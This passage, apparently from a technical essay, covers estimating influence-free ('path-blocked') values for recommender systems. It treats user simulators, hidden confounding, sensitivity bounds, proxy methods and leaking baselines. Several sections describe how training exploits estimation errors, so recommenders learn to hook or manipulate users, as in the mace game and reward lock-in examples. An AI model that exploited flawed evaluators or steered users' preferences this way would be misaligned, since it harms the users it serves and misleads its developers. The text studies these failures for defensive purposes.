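Even a simulator with a good test score may have serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten kinds of fault into a simulator and checked whether existing evaluation suites gave it lower scores (*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, November 2026). For example, they told the simulated user to approve broken work, pursue a different goal, or favour one agent by excusing its mistakes and praising it more warmly.

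Of the four earlier suites, three detected six, five and six of the ten faults. The fourth, the behavioural part of the index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, detected none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

One fault, ending conversations early, improved some scores in the suite that Zhou and colleagues propose. Their unmodified simulator's conversations ran longer than those of real users, so ending them early brought their length closer to the real average, even though the simulated users left before checking the work.

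The new suite detected all ten faults, each with at least one of its measures. It detected the favouritism by comparing the simulator's ranking of agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. This measure worked well when all the sampled conversations with the favoured agent were biased, but was barely better than chance when only a tenth were. In a separate comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real people.

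Favouritism is a particular problem for path-blocked estimates because they are used to compare policies, and a simulator that responds too favourably to one policy biases the comparison. The suite's solution isn't available here, because there is no observed ranking of policies by path-blocked value to check the simulator against. An analyst can still check whether the simulator ranks policies correctly by their ordinary reward.

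The new suite doesn't test preference change either. It compares each simulated user with the original person and gives a lower score if the goal has changed. That makes sense for most evaluations, but it would penalize a simulator that correctly predicted how a new agent would change someone's goals.

### Checks before using a simulator

The easiest check is to hold out some people from training and compare the model's predictions with their choices. Comparing after the model has run for many steps is better because it exposes errors that build up. A model that fails under the logging policy is unlikely to work under another one. Passing this check doesn't rule out either of the two explanations of hooked visitors above.

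A harder test uses a policy whose data was not used to fit the model. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each task to a good recommender or a deliberately confusing one. They built simulators from the conversations with the good recommender and tested them with the bad one. These simulators showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. A simulator that relied only on a prompt adapted less realistically.

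A trained classifier still identified nearly all of the successful simulators' conversations as artificial. The test also covers only one change of policy within short shopping sessions. For a path-blocked estimate, the held-out policy should resemble the candidate policy, and the comparison should cover people's later states as well as their immediate reactions.

A simulator can fail this test because of how it was trained. According to *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), developers often train simulators on labels added after a conversation ends. These labels partly reflect what the logging policy did. For example, a simulator trained to play "a visitor who ends up hooked" would tend to end up hooked even if the new policy showed only balanced content. The paper recommends using labels that are known in advance or updated at each step, or making the policy an input to the simulator.

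Randomised exposures give the most direct evidence of change. In the earlier example, the platform could randomly show bait or balanced content at the first visit, then show everyone balanced content at the second. If bait hooks people, the two groups will click at different rates (57% and 52%) on the second visit. If people arrive hooked, the rates will be equal. This comparison doesn't depend on a choice model. With about 1,600 visitors in each group, the platform would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

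Such a trial should measure people's states and continue long enough for those states to change. The trial with medical interns did both, but none of the 2026 simulator studies above did. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) shows why later measurements are needed, since people in that study often revised their ratings of a language model's answers after acting on them.

People should report their own states where possible. In the clothes-shopping study, Meshi and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were at each turn and compared their answers with the judgments of outsiders who read the conversation. The correlation was only about 0.16, whether the outsider was a person or a language model. The outsiders agreed with each other much more, at 0.58, so two judges can agree about someone's state and both be wrong.

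Running several simulators and reporting the range of results can reveal when a conclusion depends on one of them, but agreement between them is weak evidence if they share the same faults. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. Most of the simulators behaved like one another and quite differently from people. Combining simulators with different strengths came closer to real behaviour than using each one alone.

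For estimates that block human influence, the rival simulators should differ in how they assume content changes people. One could assume rapid change, another slow change, and a third fixed tastes. If all three fit the logs but rank the candidate policies differently, the analyst knows which randomised trial to run next.

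## Correcting for causes the logs do not record

All the estimators so far assume that no unlogged variable affects more than one of content, state and click. If one does, the importance sampling, plug-in and multiply robust estimators all converge to the same wrong number, because they all compute the same formula.

### A hidden trait that affects exposure

Suppose half of the visitors in the running example are prone to bait. The recommender identified them from browsing histories that the platform didn't keep, so it showed them bait 80% of the time and showed it to everyone else 20% of the time. Bait still hooks 70% of each group and balanced content hooks 20%, but the groups click on bait at different rates.

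| Visitors | Click rate on bait if calm | Click rate on bait if hooked |
|---|---|---|
| Prone | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Others | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The averages are the same as before, so bait's true path-blocked value is still 0.42. But prone visitors make up 80% of the bait rows. In those rows, calm people click 42% of the time and hooked people 96%, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.528. If both groups click on balanced content at the usual rates, its value stays at 0.52, so bait wrongly ranks first.

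In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) explains why weighting doesn't help. The analyst divides by the probability of an action given the recorded state, but the logging policy's probability also depended on the hidden trait. A platform that saved the probability each visitor actually faced could divide by 0.8 or 0.2 as appropriate and get 0.42. The problem is therefore worst when the platform lost those probabilities, or when people chose the content themselves.

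A small error of this kind can grow over many steps. In one of Rawat's examples, a hidden grade affects both how fast an engine wears out and whether its owner keeps it. Estimates from the log put a kept engine's chance of deteriorating at 60%, when the true figure is 50%. This error lowers the estimated long-run value of a maintenance policy from 5.34 to 4.74.

### A hidden trait that affects the human state

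Suppose the platform shows bait or balanced content at random, so the trait no longer affects exposure. Click rates on bait are the same as in the table above, but prone visitors are also easier to hook.

| Visitors | Hooked after bait | Hooked after balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Prone | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Others | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Assuming cross-world independence within each group, prone visitors in their baseline states would click on bait at a rate of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.70, and the others at 0.10. Bait's true path-blocked value is therefore 0.40, but the formula gives 0.319.

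The error arises because the formula uses people who stay calm after bait to stand in for people who would be calm after balanced content. Only one in six of the people who stay calm after bait is prone, because bait hooks nearly all the prone visitors. Among people who would be calm after balanced content, 37.5% are prone. This second group would click on bait 25% of the time while calm, but the calm people in the bait rows click only 17% of the time. Replacing each visitor's own baseline state with a random draw doesn't fix the error, since the correct answer becomes 0.42 and the formula still gives 0.319.

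*Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) notes that this bias can occur even in randomised experiments, because the experimenter usually doesn't control the mediator.

In this example, the bias makes bait look worse than it is but doesn't change the ranking. The bias can also make bait look better than it is. If the people who click on bait most were jaded and hard to hook, so that the two rows of hooking rates were swapped, bait's true value would be 0.44, but the formula would give 0.521, which would put bait just ahead of balanced content.

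### Imperfect measures of the state

Platforms usually use clicks, viewing time or the text of messages to infer whether someone is hooked, and they are sometimes wrong. In the original running example, which has no hidden trait, a state label that was wrong 10% of the time at random would raise the estimate for bait to 0.54. Of every 100 people who saw bait, 30 are calm and 70 are hooked. The label would mark 34 of them as calm, but 7 of those are really hooked and click 90% of the time. Including those 7 raises the click rate among people labelled calm from 30% to 42%.

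| Labels that are wrong | Estimate for bait |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| 8% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.72 |

Balanced content stays at 0.52 throughout, so an error rate of about 8% is enough for bait to tie with it. At 50%, the label is noise and the estimate for bait returns to its full ordinary value. Any influence that the label misses is counted as a direct effect of the content. The same happens if the label covers only part of the delicate state, such as mood but not trust.

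Real labels may be much worse than this, judging by how poorly outsiders guessed shoppers' satisfaction in the clothes-shopping study.

An analyst who knows the error rates, for example from a survey of a few hundred users, can use them to calculate the true proportions and click rates from the labels. This calculation is valid only if the errors are unrelated to the clicks. *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* makes a similar restriction. It gives conditions for correcting classical measurement error, which is random noise added to the true value.

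A state inferred from clicks breaks that condition. In the extreme case, the platform labels everyone who clicks as "hooked" and everyone else as "calm". The click rate on bait is then 1 among "hooked" people and 0 among "calm" ones, and 52% of people are "hooked" after balanced content. The formula gives 0.52 for bait and would give the same value for any other content. Using this label blocks the whole reward, so the estimate can't rank content. Labels should therefore come from a different source than the reward.

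### Randomised exposure

Randomising what people see removes the bias caused by a trait that affects exposure. This assumes that the people in the trial resemble those the candidate policy will serve, and that one person's exposure doesn't affect another's behaviour. If a trait affects the state, the platform also has to measure that trait before exposure and apply the formula separately to each type of visitor. In the example, this would give 0.70 for prone visitors and 0.10 for the others, which average to the correct value of 0.40.

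A trial that measures only clicks can still help if a large log contains the states. According to *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding*, an analyst can estimate the effect that passes through the mediator despite a hidden trait that affects both action and outcome, as long as the mediator and the trait don't interact. Here, that condition means being hooked adds the same amount to everyone's click rate. The analyst could then take bait's ordinary value from the trial and subtract the part due to hooking, estimated from the log.

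In the exposure example, being hooked adds 0.5 for prone visitors and 0.7 for the others, so the condition fails. The log gives an estimate of 0.27 for the part due to hooking, but the true value is 0.30. Subtracting 0.27 from the trial's 0.72 gives 0.45, which is slightly too high, but balanced content still ranks first.

### Limits on hidden influence

Without a trial, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly a hidden trait affects exposure and compute the range of values that remain possible. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, do this for ordinary policy values. Let $e(a,x)$ be the probability of action *a* in context *x*, and $e(a,x,u)$ the probability for someone who also has hidden trait *u*. They assume

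$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{e(a,x)}{1-e(a,x)}\cdot\frac{1-e(a,x,u)}{e(a,x,u)}\le\Gamma$$

so that the trait multiplies or divides the odds of an action by at most $\Gamma$. In the exposure example, the overall odds of seeing bait are 1, but they are 4 for prone visitors and 1/4 for the others, so $\Gamma$ = 4.

Each bait row's correct weight then lies between 0.625 and 2.5, relative to an average of 1. The upper bound gives a weight of 2.5 to the 20% of rows with the highest rewards and 0.625 to the rest. The lower bound gives 2.5 to the 20% with the lowest rewards and 0.625 to the rest. People click in 79.8% of the bait rows, so bait's ordinary value is between 0.50 and 0.87, which includes the true value of 0.72.

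Because the trait in this example doesn't affect the state, we can apply the same weights separately to calm and hooked people. The path-blocked value is then between 0.39 and 0.71 for bait, and between 0.33 and 0.70 for balanced content. These ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the log which content is better. Choosing the content with the better worst case would wrongly select bait.

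The worst-case approach did better in tests by Hess and colleagues. On simulated data with $\Gamma$ = 8, their policy improved on random choice by 0.66, compared with 0.07 for a policy learned with a standard doubly robust estimator. With $\Gamma$ = 2, the standard policy was slightly better, improving on random choice by 1.30 compared with 1.12 for theirs. They gave their method the correct $\Gamma$ in both cases. In practice, the analyst has to choose $\Gamma$ from knowledge of the setting, although in a further test at $\Gamma$ = 7 their method still worked well with wrong values.

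Bounds are much less useful over several steps. Rawat describes 2020 results by Namkoong and colleagues in which hidden influence on every decision makes the range grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In their medical examples, the bounds were uninformative at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5. When hidden influence affected only one decision, the bounds could still separate policies at values above 5. Other methods in Rawat's survey handle long processes by assuming that the hidden cause's value at each step doesn't depend on the past once the current state is known. A lasting trait, such as being prone to bait, violates this assumption.

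Some bounds assume no limit on hidden causes. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, derives such bounds for sequences of decisions and uses them to test simulators. The bounds can show that a simulator's predictions are inconsistent with the data, even when the data can't determine the right predictions.

For a trait that affects state and reward in a randomised trial, Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, derive a bound with just two inputs. Adapted to give an upper limit on bait's value, the inputs are:

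- $R_1$, the most that any type's share among people in a given state after balanced content can exceed its share among people in that state after bait, as a ratio.
- $R_2$, the largest ratio between two types' click rates on bait in the same state.

The true value is then at most the formula's answer multiplied by

$$\frac{R_1R_2}{R_1+R_2-1}$$

In the example, prone visitors are 37.5% of calm visitors after balanced content and 16.7% after bait, so $R_1$ is 2.25. Calm prone visitors click on bait at five times the rate of other calm visitors, so $R_2$ is 5. These give a factor of 1.8, so bait's value is at most 0.319 × 1.8 = 0.57. This limit is too high to rule out bait. But the trait matters less among hooked visitors, where the same calculation gives a factor of 1.08. Using a separate factor for each state lowers the limit to 0.44, so balanced content must be better than bait.

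An analyst who can't guess the inputs can report how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. For bait to be worth 0.52 when the formula gives 0.319, both inputs would have to be at least 1.63 and the larger one at least 2.64. Ding and VanderWeele make this calculation for a gene variant that appears to raise the risk of lung cancer by a factor of 1.72 through paths other than smoking. For a hidden cause to account for that whole increase, both inputs would have to be above 1.72 and one above 2.83.

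### Adjusting the formula directly

Ou and colleagues offer a sensitivity analysis that produces an adjusted estimate instead of a range. The analyst specifies how people who end up in a state differ from those who don't. For content *b* and state *z*, the difference is

$$t(b,z)=\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{bait},z}\mid b,\,Z=z]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{bait},z}\mid b,\,Z\neq z]$$

Both terms concern clicks on bait by people placed in state *z*. The first is for people who reached that state by themselves after seeing *b*, and the second is for people who didn't. If the usual assumptions hold, every *t* is zero. Otherwise, the click rate for each state in the formula becomes

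$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{bait},z]+t(\text{balanced},z)\{1-P(z\mid\text{balanced})\}-t(\text{bait},z)\{1-P(z\mid\text{bait})\}$$

In the state example, people who stay calm after balanced content would click on bait 25% of the time while calm. People who become hooked after balanced content would click on bait 50% of the time if they were calm, so *t*(balanced, calm) is -0.25. The corresponding difference after bait is -0.19. The adjusted click rate for calm people is 0.167 - 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.19 × 0.7 = 0.25. For hooked people, the differences are 0.125 and 0.095, and the adjusted rate is 1.0. The estimate is therefore 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.40, the correct value.

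Nobody can observe these four differences in practice, so the analyst tries a range of plausible values. If all four were half as large, the estimate would be 0.36. For bait to match balanced content, they would have to be about 2.5 times as large, but the adjusted click rate for hooked people would then be above 1, which is impossible. Scaling all four differences by the same factor therefore can't change the ranking.

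The method requires categorical delicate states and a single default sequence of actions. With several visits, the analyst needs values of *t* for each visit, and these values may depend on everything before that visit. The adjusted estimator is also less robust than the original, because every model of the states has to be correct. Only the reward model and the action models can still make up for each other's errors.

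### Proxy variables

If the log contains indirect signs of a hidden trait, the analyst may be able to correct for the trait without measuring it. This approach, called proximal inference, needs two proxies with different roles.

Suppose new users answer a question about whether they enjoy sensational headlines. In the exposure example, 80% of prone visitors say yes and 30% of the others do, so the overall rate is 55%. The log also records whether each visitor arrived through a gossip site, which influenced what the recommender showed them. Among calm people who saw bait, the two groups of arrivals look like this:

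| How they arrived | Said yes | Clicked on bait |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip site | 75% | 46% |
| Elsewhere | 60% | 34% |

A 15-point difference in yes answers goes with a 12-point difference in clicks. Extending this line to the overall yes rate of 55% gives a click rate of 30%, which is the true average for calm people. The same calculation for hooked people gives 90%, and the path-blocked value is 0.42. The line serves as a bridge function, which converts a proxy into the outcome it predicts.

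The calculation assumes that the survey answer is related to the content and the state only through the trait. It also assumes that the route of arrival is related to the survey answer, the state and the clicks only through the trait and the content shown. A visitor who has just read gossip may be in the mood to click, which would break the second assumption.

Both proxies must also carry enough information about the trait, a requirement called completeness. If visitors from both routes gave the same answers, there would be no line to extend. Even with a 15-point difference in their answers, small errors in the click rates cause larger errors in the estimate.

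Two papers from 2026 extend proxy methods to path-specific effects. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows a hidden cause to affect the action, the recanting witness, the mediator and the outcome. Its example is the effect of prenatal care on premature birth through pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication. Smoking is the recanting witness, and the hidden cause is exposure to violence or racism, which may influence all four variables but isn't in the records. The paper derives four ways to compute the effect from different combinations of bridge functions, and an estimator that is correct in large samples if any one of the combinations is right.

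Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, deal with an unrecorded witness, as would happen if the platform had no record of who turned notifications on. Here the proxies stand in for the witness. If the witness is categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the witness has. Unlike Bai and colleagues, they don't also allow a hidden cause that affects everything else. They allow one shared by the witness and the outcome, but not one shared by the mediator and the outcome, which is the problem in the state example.

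Neither method estimates the value that Farquhar and colleagues want. Both cut only the direct arrow from the action to the mediator, so bait keeps its full ordinary value in the notifications example. They also handle only a single action.

Proxies have worked for estimating ordinary values over several steps. Rawat describes a sepsis simulation by Bennett and Kallus in which doctors knew patients' diabetes status but the analyst's data recorded it only partly. The corrected estimates used earlier and current clinical observations as the two proxies, and they ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where uncorrected estimates failed.

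### Logs, a small experiment and replay

Language models allow another approach, because a developer can run a different model on a logged prompt and see what it would have replied. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses this to compare models when users choose their own model. Someone who likes concise writing may pick a concise model and also rate its answers highly, so comparing the models' average ratings in the log also means comparing different kinds of users.

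They combine a large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on any saved context. If *X* is the context, *M* the reply and *Y* the rating, they first define a scoring rule from the experiment alone:

$$r^*(x,m)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\,M=m,\,\text{experiment}]$$

Their theorem then gives the value of model *a* in context *x* as

$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[r^*(x,M)\big]$$

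The formula averages the scores of replies generated by model *a*. It does not include the log, which can make the scoring rule more precise but isn't needed for the comparison to be valid.

The theorem rests on a causal graph in which the choice of model affects the rating only through the reply, plus five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- The simulator produces the same distribution of replies as the real system, and the experiment covers those replies.
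- Given the context, the reply and the user's hidden state, ratings follow the same distribution in the log, in the experiment and after deployment.
- Given the context and the model, the reply doesn't depend on the user's hidden state.
- The experiment's contexts represent the population of interest.

The proof uses random assignment and the fourth assumption to show that, within a context, the user's hidden state is unrelated to both the model and the reply in the experiment. The experiment's ratings therefore reflect how the whole population would rate each reply. The third assumption allows the same scoring rule to be used for deployment, the simulator supplies the replies, and the fifth assumption justifies averaging over contexts.

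Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating the scoring rule. In one benchmark, 20 models summarized 48 news articles, and a language model rated the summaries. They measured regret, the reward lost by recommending a model other than the best one for each article, and averaged the results over 48 settings.

| Method | Use of the log | Regret above the best method in each setting |
|---|---|---|
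| CVCI | Pools logged and experimental ratings | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses logged ratings alone | 7.9% |
| Grounded | Fits ratings from the log, then corrects them with the experiment | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | 8.8% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits ratings from the log, then pools both sources for the correction | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns features from the log, then fits experimental ratings | 77.6% |

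The log helped most when experimental ratings were scarce. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 experimental ones, regret was 0.0170 for the experiment alone and 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121. It also had lower regret than CVCI (0.0376 versus 0.0423) when a sharper reward function gave credit mainly to summaries with very high scores.

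A second benchmark used software fixes proposed by coding agents. Representation-EXP, the worst method for summaries, was among the best here when the reward depended mainly on the size and focus of a fix. Methods that used logged ratings outperformed it when the reward's weight on whether the fix worked was above about 0.25.

The models' outputs were real, but Jin and Syrgkanis created the logs and experiments by resampling the same stored outputs. The benchmarks therefore compare estimators and don't test the theorem. The confounding may also have had only mild effects, since using logged ratings alone performed almost as well as the best method on summaries. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

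The design doesn't extend to path-blocked values. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict it to single replies, because in a longer exchange the user's hidden state affects later replies and the fourth assumption fails. This excludes repeated interaction, where influence on people has the most time to build up. Even for a single reply, the method estimates ordinary value, so a flattering answer gets full credit for improving the rater's mood.

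Applying the same theorem to the person's state instead of the reply would require a simulator that reproduces how people change. It would also require that hidden traits not affect that change, but they do in the example where prone visitors are easier to hook.

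## How biased estimates bring back unsafe incentives

In earlier sections, estimation errors led an analyst to prefer the wrong content. These errors matter more when a company trains a system on the estimate, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, even if the score is wrong. Some errors reward the system for influencing people, which is the incentive that path-blocking is meant to remove. Other errors don't reward influence but still give a harmful action the highest score.

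### Leakage from the action into the baseline

Suppose the baseline for each kind of content partly reflects that same content, so that a share *L* of it comes from people's states after they saw the content. Balanced content is the default, so its baseline stays at 20% hooked and its value at 0.52. Bait's baseline moves from 20% towards 70%, and its value becomes

$$0.3+0.6\,(0.2+0.5L)=0.42+0.3L$$

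Bait overtakes balanced content once *L* exceeds one third. At that point, 37% of bait's baseline is hooked, slightly less than the 40% needed when both share a baseline. Less contamination is needed because the leak raises only the score of the content that hooks people.

A smaller leak still leaves an incentive to hook people. Suppose *L* is 0.1 and the recommender finds a new version of balanced content that has the same click rates but hooks 30% of people instead of 20%. The new version scores 0.521 and the old one 0.520, so a long enough training run will favour the new one. Without the leak, both would score 0.52.

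*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) suggested keeping this leak out of a model of users' original opinions by training the model on single posts, as described earlier, or by treating posts as independent of one another. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) objected that posts aren't independent in practice, and that using one post per user would severely limit the training data. Platforms usually pool clicks from many users to model opinions, which makes it hard to separate original opinions from influenced ones.

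In another example from the same commenter, a user is shown up to five posts and leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click a cat post 50% of the time. They click a first panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes keen enough to click every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get 0.97. If the user's interest in pandas stays at its original level, five panda posts get 0.66, so a path-blocked recommender shows cats. But if its model of original opinions comes from people who had already seen panda posts, it will overestimate the click rate for the later ones. It will show pandas if that estimate exceeds about 63%.

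Farquhar and colleagues found a flaw in context-swapping, an earlier method by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The method moves recommenders between groups of users to keep the recommenders from benefiting from their own influence. However, each recommender returns to the same users every few steps, so context-swapping weakens the control incentive without removing it.

### Contaminated baselines

A baseline can also be wrong even when it doesn't depend on the current action. Suppose the analyst treats new visitors as uninfluenced, but earlier recommenders have hooked half of them. Bait then scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60 and balanced content scores 0.55, so the new recommender shows bait. The people it hooks may end up in the next "uninfluenced" sample.

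Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a related problem "reward lock-in". If designers measure Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he recovered, the system would convert him again. Measuring his preferences again from time to time might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same content.

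### What an inaccurate baseline still achieves

Farquhar and colleagues argue that even inaccurate baselines remove the control incentive, provided they don't depend on the action, "even indirectly". The contaminated baseline above meets this condition. Suppose the recommender can choose between ordinary bait, which hooks 70% of people, and a stronger version that hooks 95% but has the same click rates in each state. The ordinary objective gives them 0.72 and 0.87, so it favors the stronger version. With the contaminated baseline, both score 0.60. The recommender still shows bait, but it gains nothing by finding bait that hooks more people.

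This is a benefit, especially for a capable system that could find ways to influence people that its designers never thought of. But the argument concerns only the reward for changing people. It doesn't show that the highest-scoring action is harmless or that the score is close to the true path-blocked value.

The condition is also easy to break over time. Suppose a company measures a new baseline at the start of each month and compares two recommenders by their average scores. One shows balanced content and scores 0.52 in both months. The other shows bait and scores 0.42 in the first month, but 70% of its users start the second month hooked, so it then scores 0.72. Its two-month total is 1.14, against 1.04 for balanced content. Each month's baseline was independent of that month's actions, but the second baseline depended on the recommender's actions in the first month. If the company kept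 the first baseline for both months, bait's total would be 0.84, lower than the total for balanced content.

### Variables that stand in for the delicate state

The argument also assumes that the objective separates the effect of the action from the effect of the state. An analyst who estimates the objective has to learn that separation from data. If the fitted reward model attributes clicks to the action when they came from hooking people, the incentive to hook them returns even with a perfect baseline. Errors in the state labels had this effect in the previous section.

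Armstrong and Gorman describe a version of the problem that more data of the same kind can't solve. In their example, a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player and earns money when the player buys a weapon. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. A player who loses to a skilled opponent who uses the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. The designers therefore treat the player's ranking of the weapons as the delicate state and hold it at its original value.

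Losing to the mace also teaches the player how to use one. In the data, players who have learned about maces always overrate them too, so there are no examples of a player with the new knowledge and the original ranking. In one model that fits the data, the ranking causes the purchases, and the blocking works with that model. Another model fits equally well but has the knowledge causing the purchases. It predicts that players will buy the mace even with their original ranking, so the system keeps matching them with mace-wielding opponents.

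Armstrong and Gorman expect fitted models to tend towards the second kind of error. Manipulative actions correlate with high revenue, and so do their typical effects, such as knowledge of maces. Adding the player's ranking to the model may weaken these correlations, but there is no general reason for it to remove them. Carey and colleagues had already argued similarly that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy.

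Rare exceptions in the data can make the estimate worse. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks without noticing how powerful it is supposed to be. If such people are the only ones with the combination the estimate needs, the system will base its treatment of everyone on them. In the running example, the people who stay calm after very strong bait could be just as unusual.

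One of the researchers who defined control incentives replied that the concept describes an agent's instrumental goals and doesn't rule out influence as a side effect. The post's reply was that this is more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Both points seem right to me. The definition describes the model the system uses to plan, and the objection is that a model fitted to data may represent the manipulation as something else.

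### Training finds the errors

When a company picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each policy's estimate is unbiased. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and each has an independent, normally distributed estimate with a standard error of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.125 too high on average, which is more than the 0.10 difference between balanced content and bait.

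| Policies compared | Average overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 |

If the policies differ in quality, we can write each estimate as the true value plus an error, $\hat V(\pi)=V(\pi)+e(\pi)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimate. Since $\hat V(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi^*)$,

$$e(\hat\pi)-e(\pi^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)$$

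So if the chosen policy is worse than the best one, its error must exceed the best policy's error by at least the value lost. The search can exploit errors without detecting them, because it keeps whichever policies score well.

With a path-blocked objective, estimates for the most manipulative actions often have the largest errors. Content that hooks nearly everyone leaves few calm viewers in the log, yet calm people make up 80% of the baseline. Suppose a platform compares 50 kinds of balanced content with 50 kinds of bait that each hook 98% of viewers, using 1,000 rows for each kind and the click rates and baseline of the running example. Every kind of balanced content has a true value of 0.52, and every kind of bait 0.42. But each estimate for bait depends on only about 20 calm viewers and has a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.016 for balanced content. As a result, some kind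 of bait gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

Scoring the winner again on fresh logs removes this selection bias, because the chance errors that helped it win are unlikely to recur. But a simulator repeats its mistakes, so scoring the trained policy again in the same simulator doesn't remove them. If the simulator overestimates how often calm people click when they see some rare kind of bait, that error recurs in every simulated visit and gives the system a consistent reward to learn from.

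Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it can move the policy away from the data the simulator was trained on. The simulator may be accurate for the behaviour in that data, but the policy moves towards whatever earns the most simulated reward. The learned model that made a manipulative recommender look acceptable, described in the section on simulated users, was more accurate for policies similar to those in its data. A company can limit how far the policy moves from the logging policy, or keep collecting real data as the policy changes. The first option reduces how much the policy can improve, and the second exposes real people to untested policies.

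### Errors towards caution

Some errors and corrections make new policies look worse than they are, which favors whatever the platform is already doing. Suppose a logging policy shows bait 95% of the time and balanced content 5% of the time. To evaluate balanced content, the analyst must give its rows a weight of 20. If weights are capped at 5, the plain average gives balanced content only 0.05 × 5 × 0.52 = 0.13, instead of 0.52. Bait's largest weight is about 2.8, so the cap leaves its path-blocked value at the correct 0.42. The company would conclude that it should keep showing bait.

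Self-normalisation fixes this example, because all the balanced rows have the same weight and their average returns to 0.52. But as the section on importance sampling showed, combining it with clipping can inflate bait's estimate. A careful analyst therefore has to check which policy each correction favours.

A cautious choice of baseline can have the same effect. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when the designers measure his preferences. A chatbot trained to satisfy those preferences may encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would later have questioned them. The fixed baseline removes credit for changing Charlie's mind, even in ways he would have been glad of.

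Designers may also respond to uncertainty by adding more aspects of the person to the delicate state. As they add more, a system that teaches a subject or treats a phobia gets less reward for doing its job well, and in the limit it learns nothing, like the agent in the number-betting game.

### When the state isn't stable

Removing the incentive from the objective makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens only under pressure in the right places. Someone can fumble with the box, or even use it as a mallet, without opening it. In their computer security example, making users type "Delete my_repo" before they erase their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Path-blocking suits states that are hard to damage by accident but easy to damage on purpose.

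Their recommender experiment shows what happens without stability. A small neural network chooses the articles, users grow more interested in whatever they see, and each click makes that type of user more likely to return. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing networks replace the worst ones, which favours networks that have made users easier to predict.

Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-blocked objective at this selection step. They scored each network as if its users still had their baseline preferences, so a network gained nothing by changing them. Over 100 random seeds of 2,000 steps each, preferences drifted more slowly and accuracy was nearly unchanged, as reported earlier. User loyalty, which the objective didn't block, changed at about the same rate as before, as the researchers intended.

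Preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even under random recommendations. The researchers knew the simulation's rules, so errors in an estimated model can't explain the drift, which came from the environment itself. An accurate recommender shows people the topics they already like, which concentrates their preferences even if the objective doesn't reward this.

The results for context-swapping support this explanation. It slowed learning at first, and preferences drifted less. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences drifted more because better recommendations meant people saw the same topics more often.

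Harm can also follow directly from a permitted goal. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that the content a user finds most interesting, given their current views, would also radicalise them. A system that optimises only for the user's current interest would still choose it. They call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and leave them to future work. A perfect estimate would make the system better at finding this content, so improving the estimator can't replace testing whether the state is stable.

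The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post adds a simpler limit. If every post a recommender can show changes people's opinions, it will influence them whichever posts it picks. To avoid this, the platform has to change what it offers or sometimes show nothing.

### What training on unblocked feedback can produce

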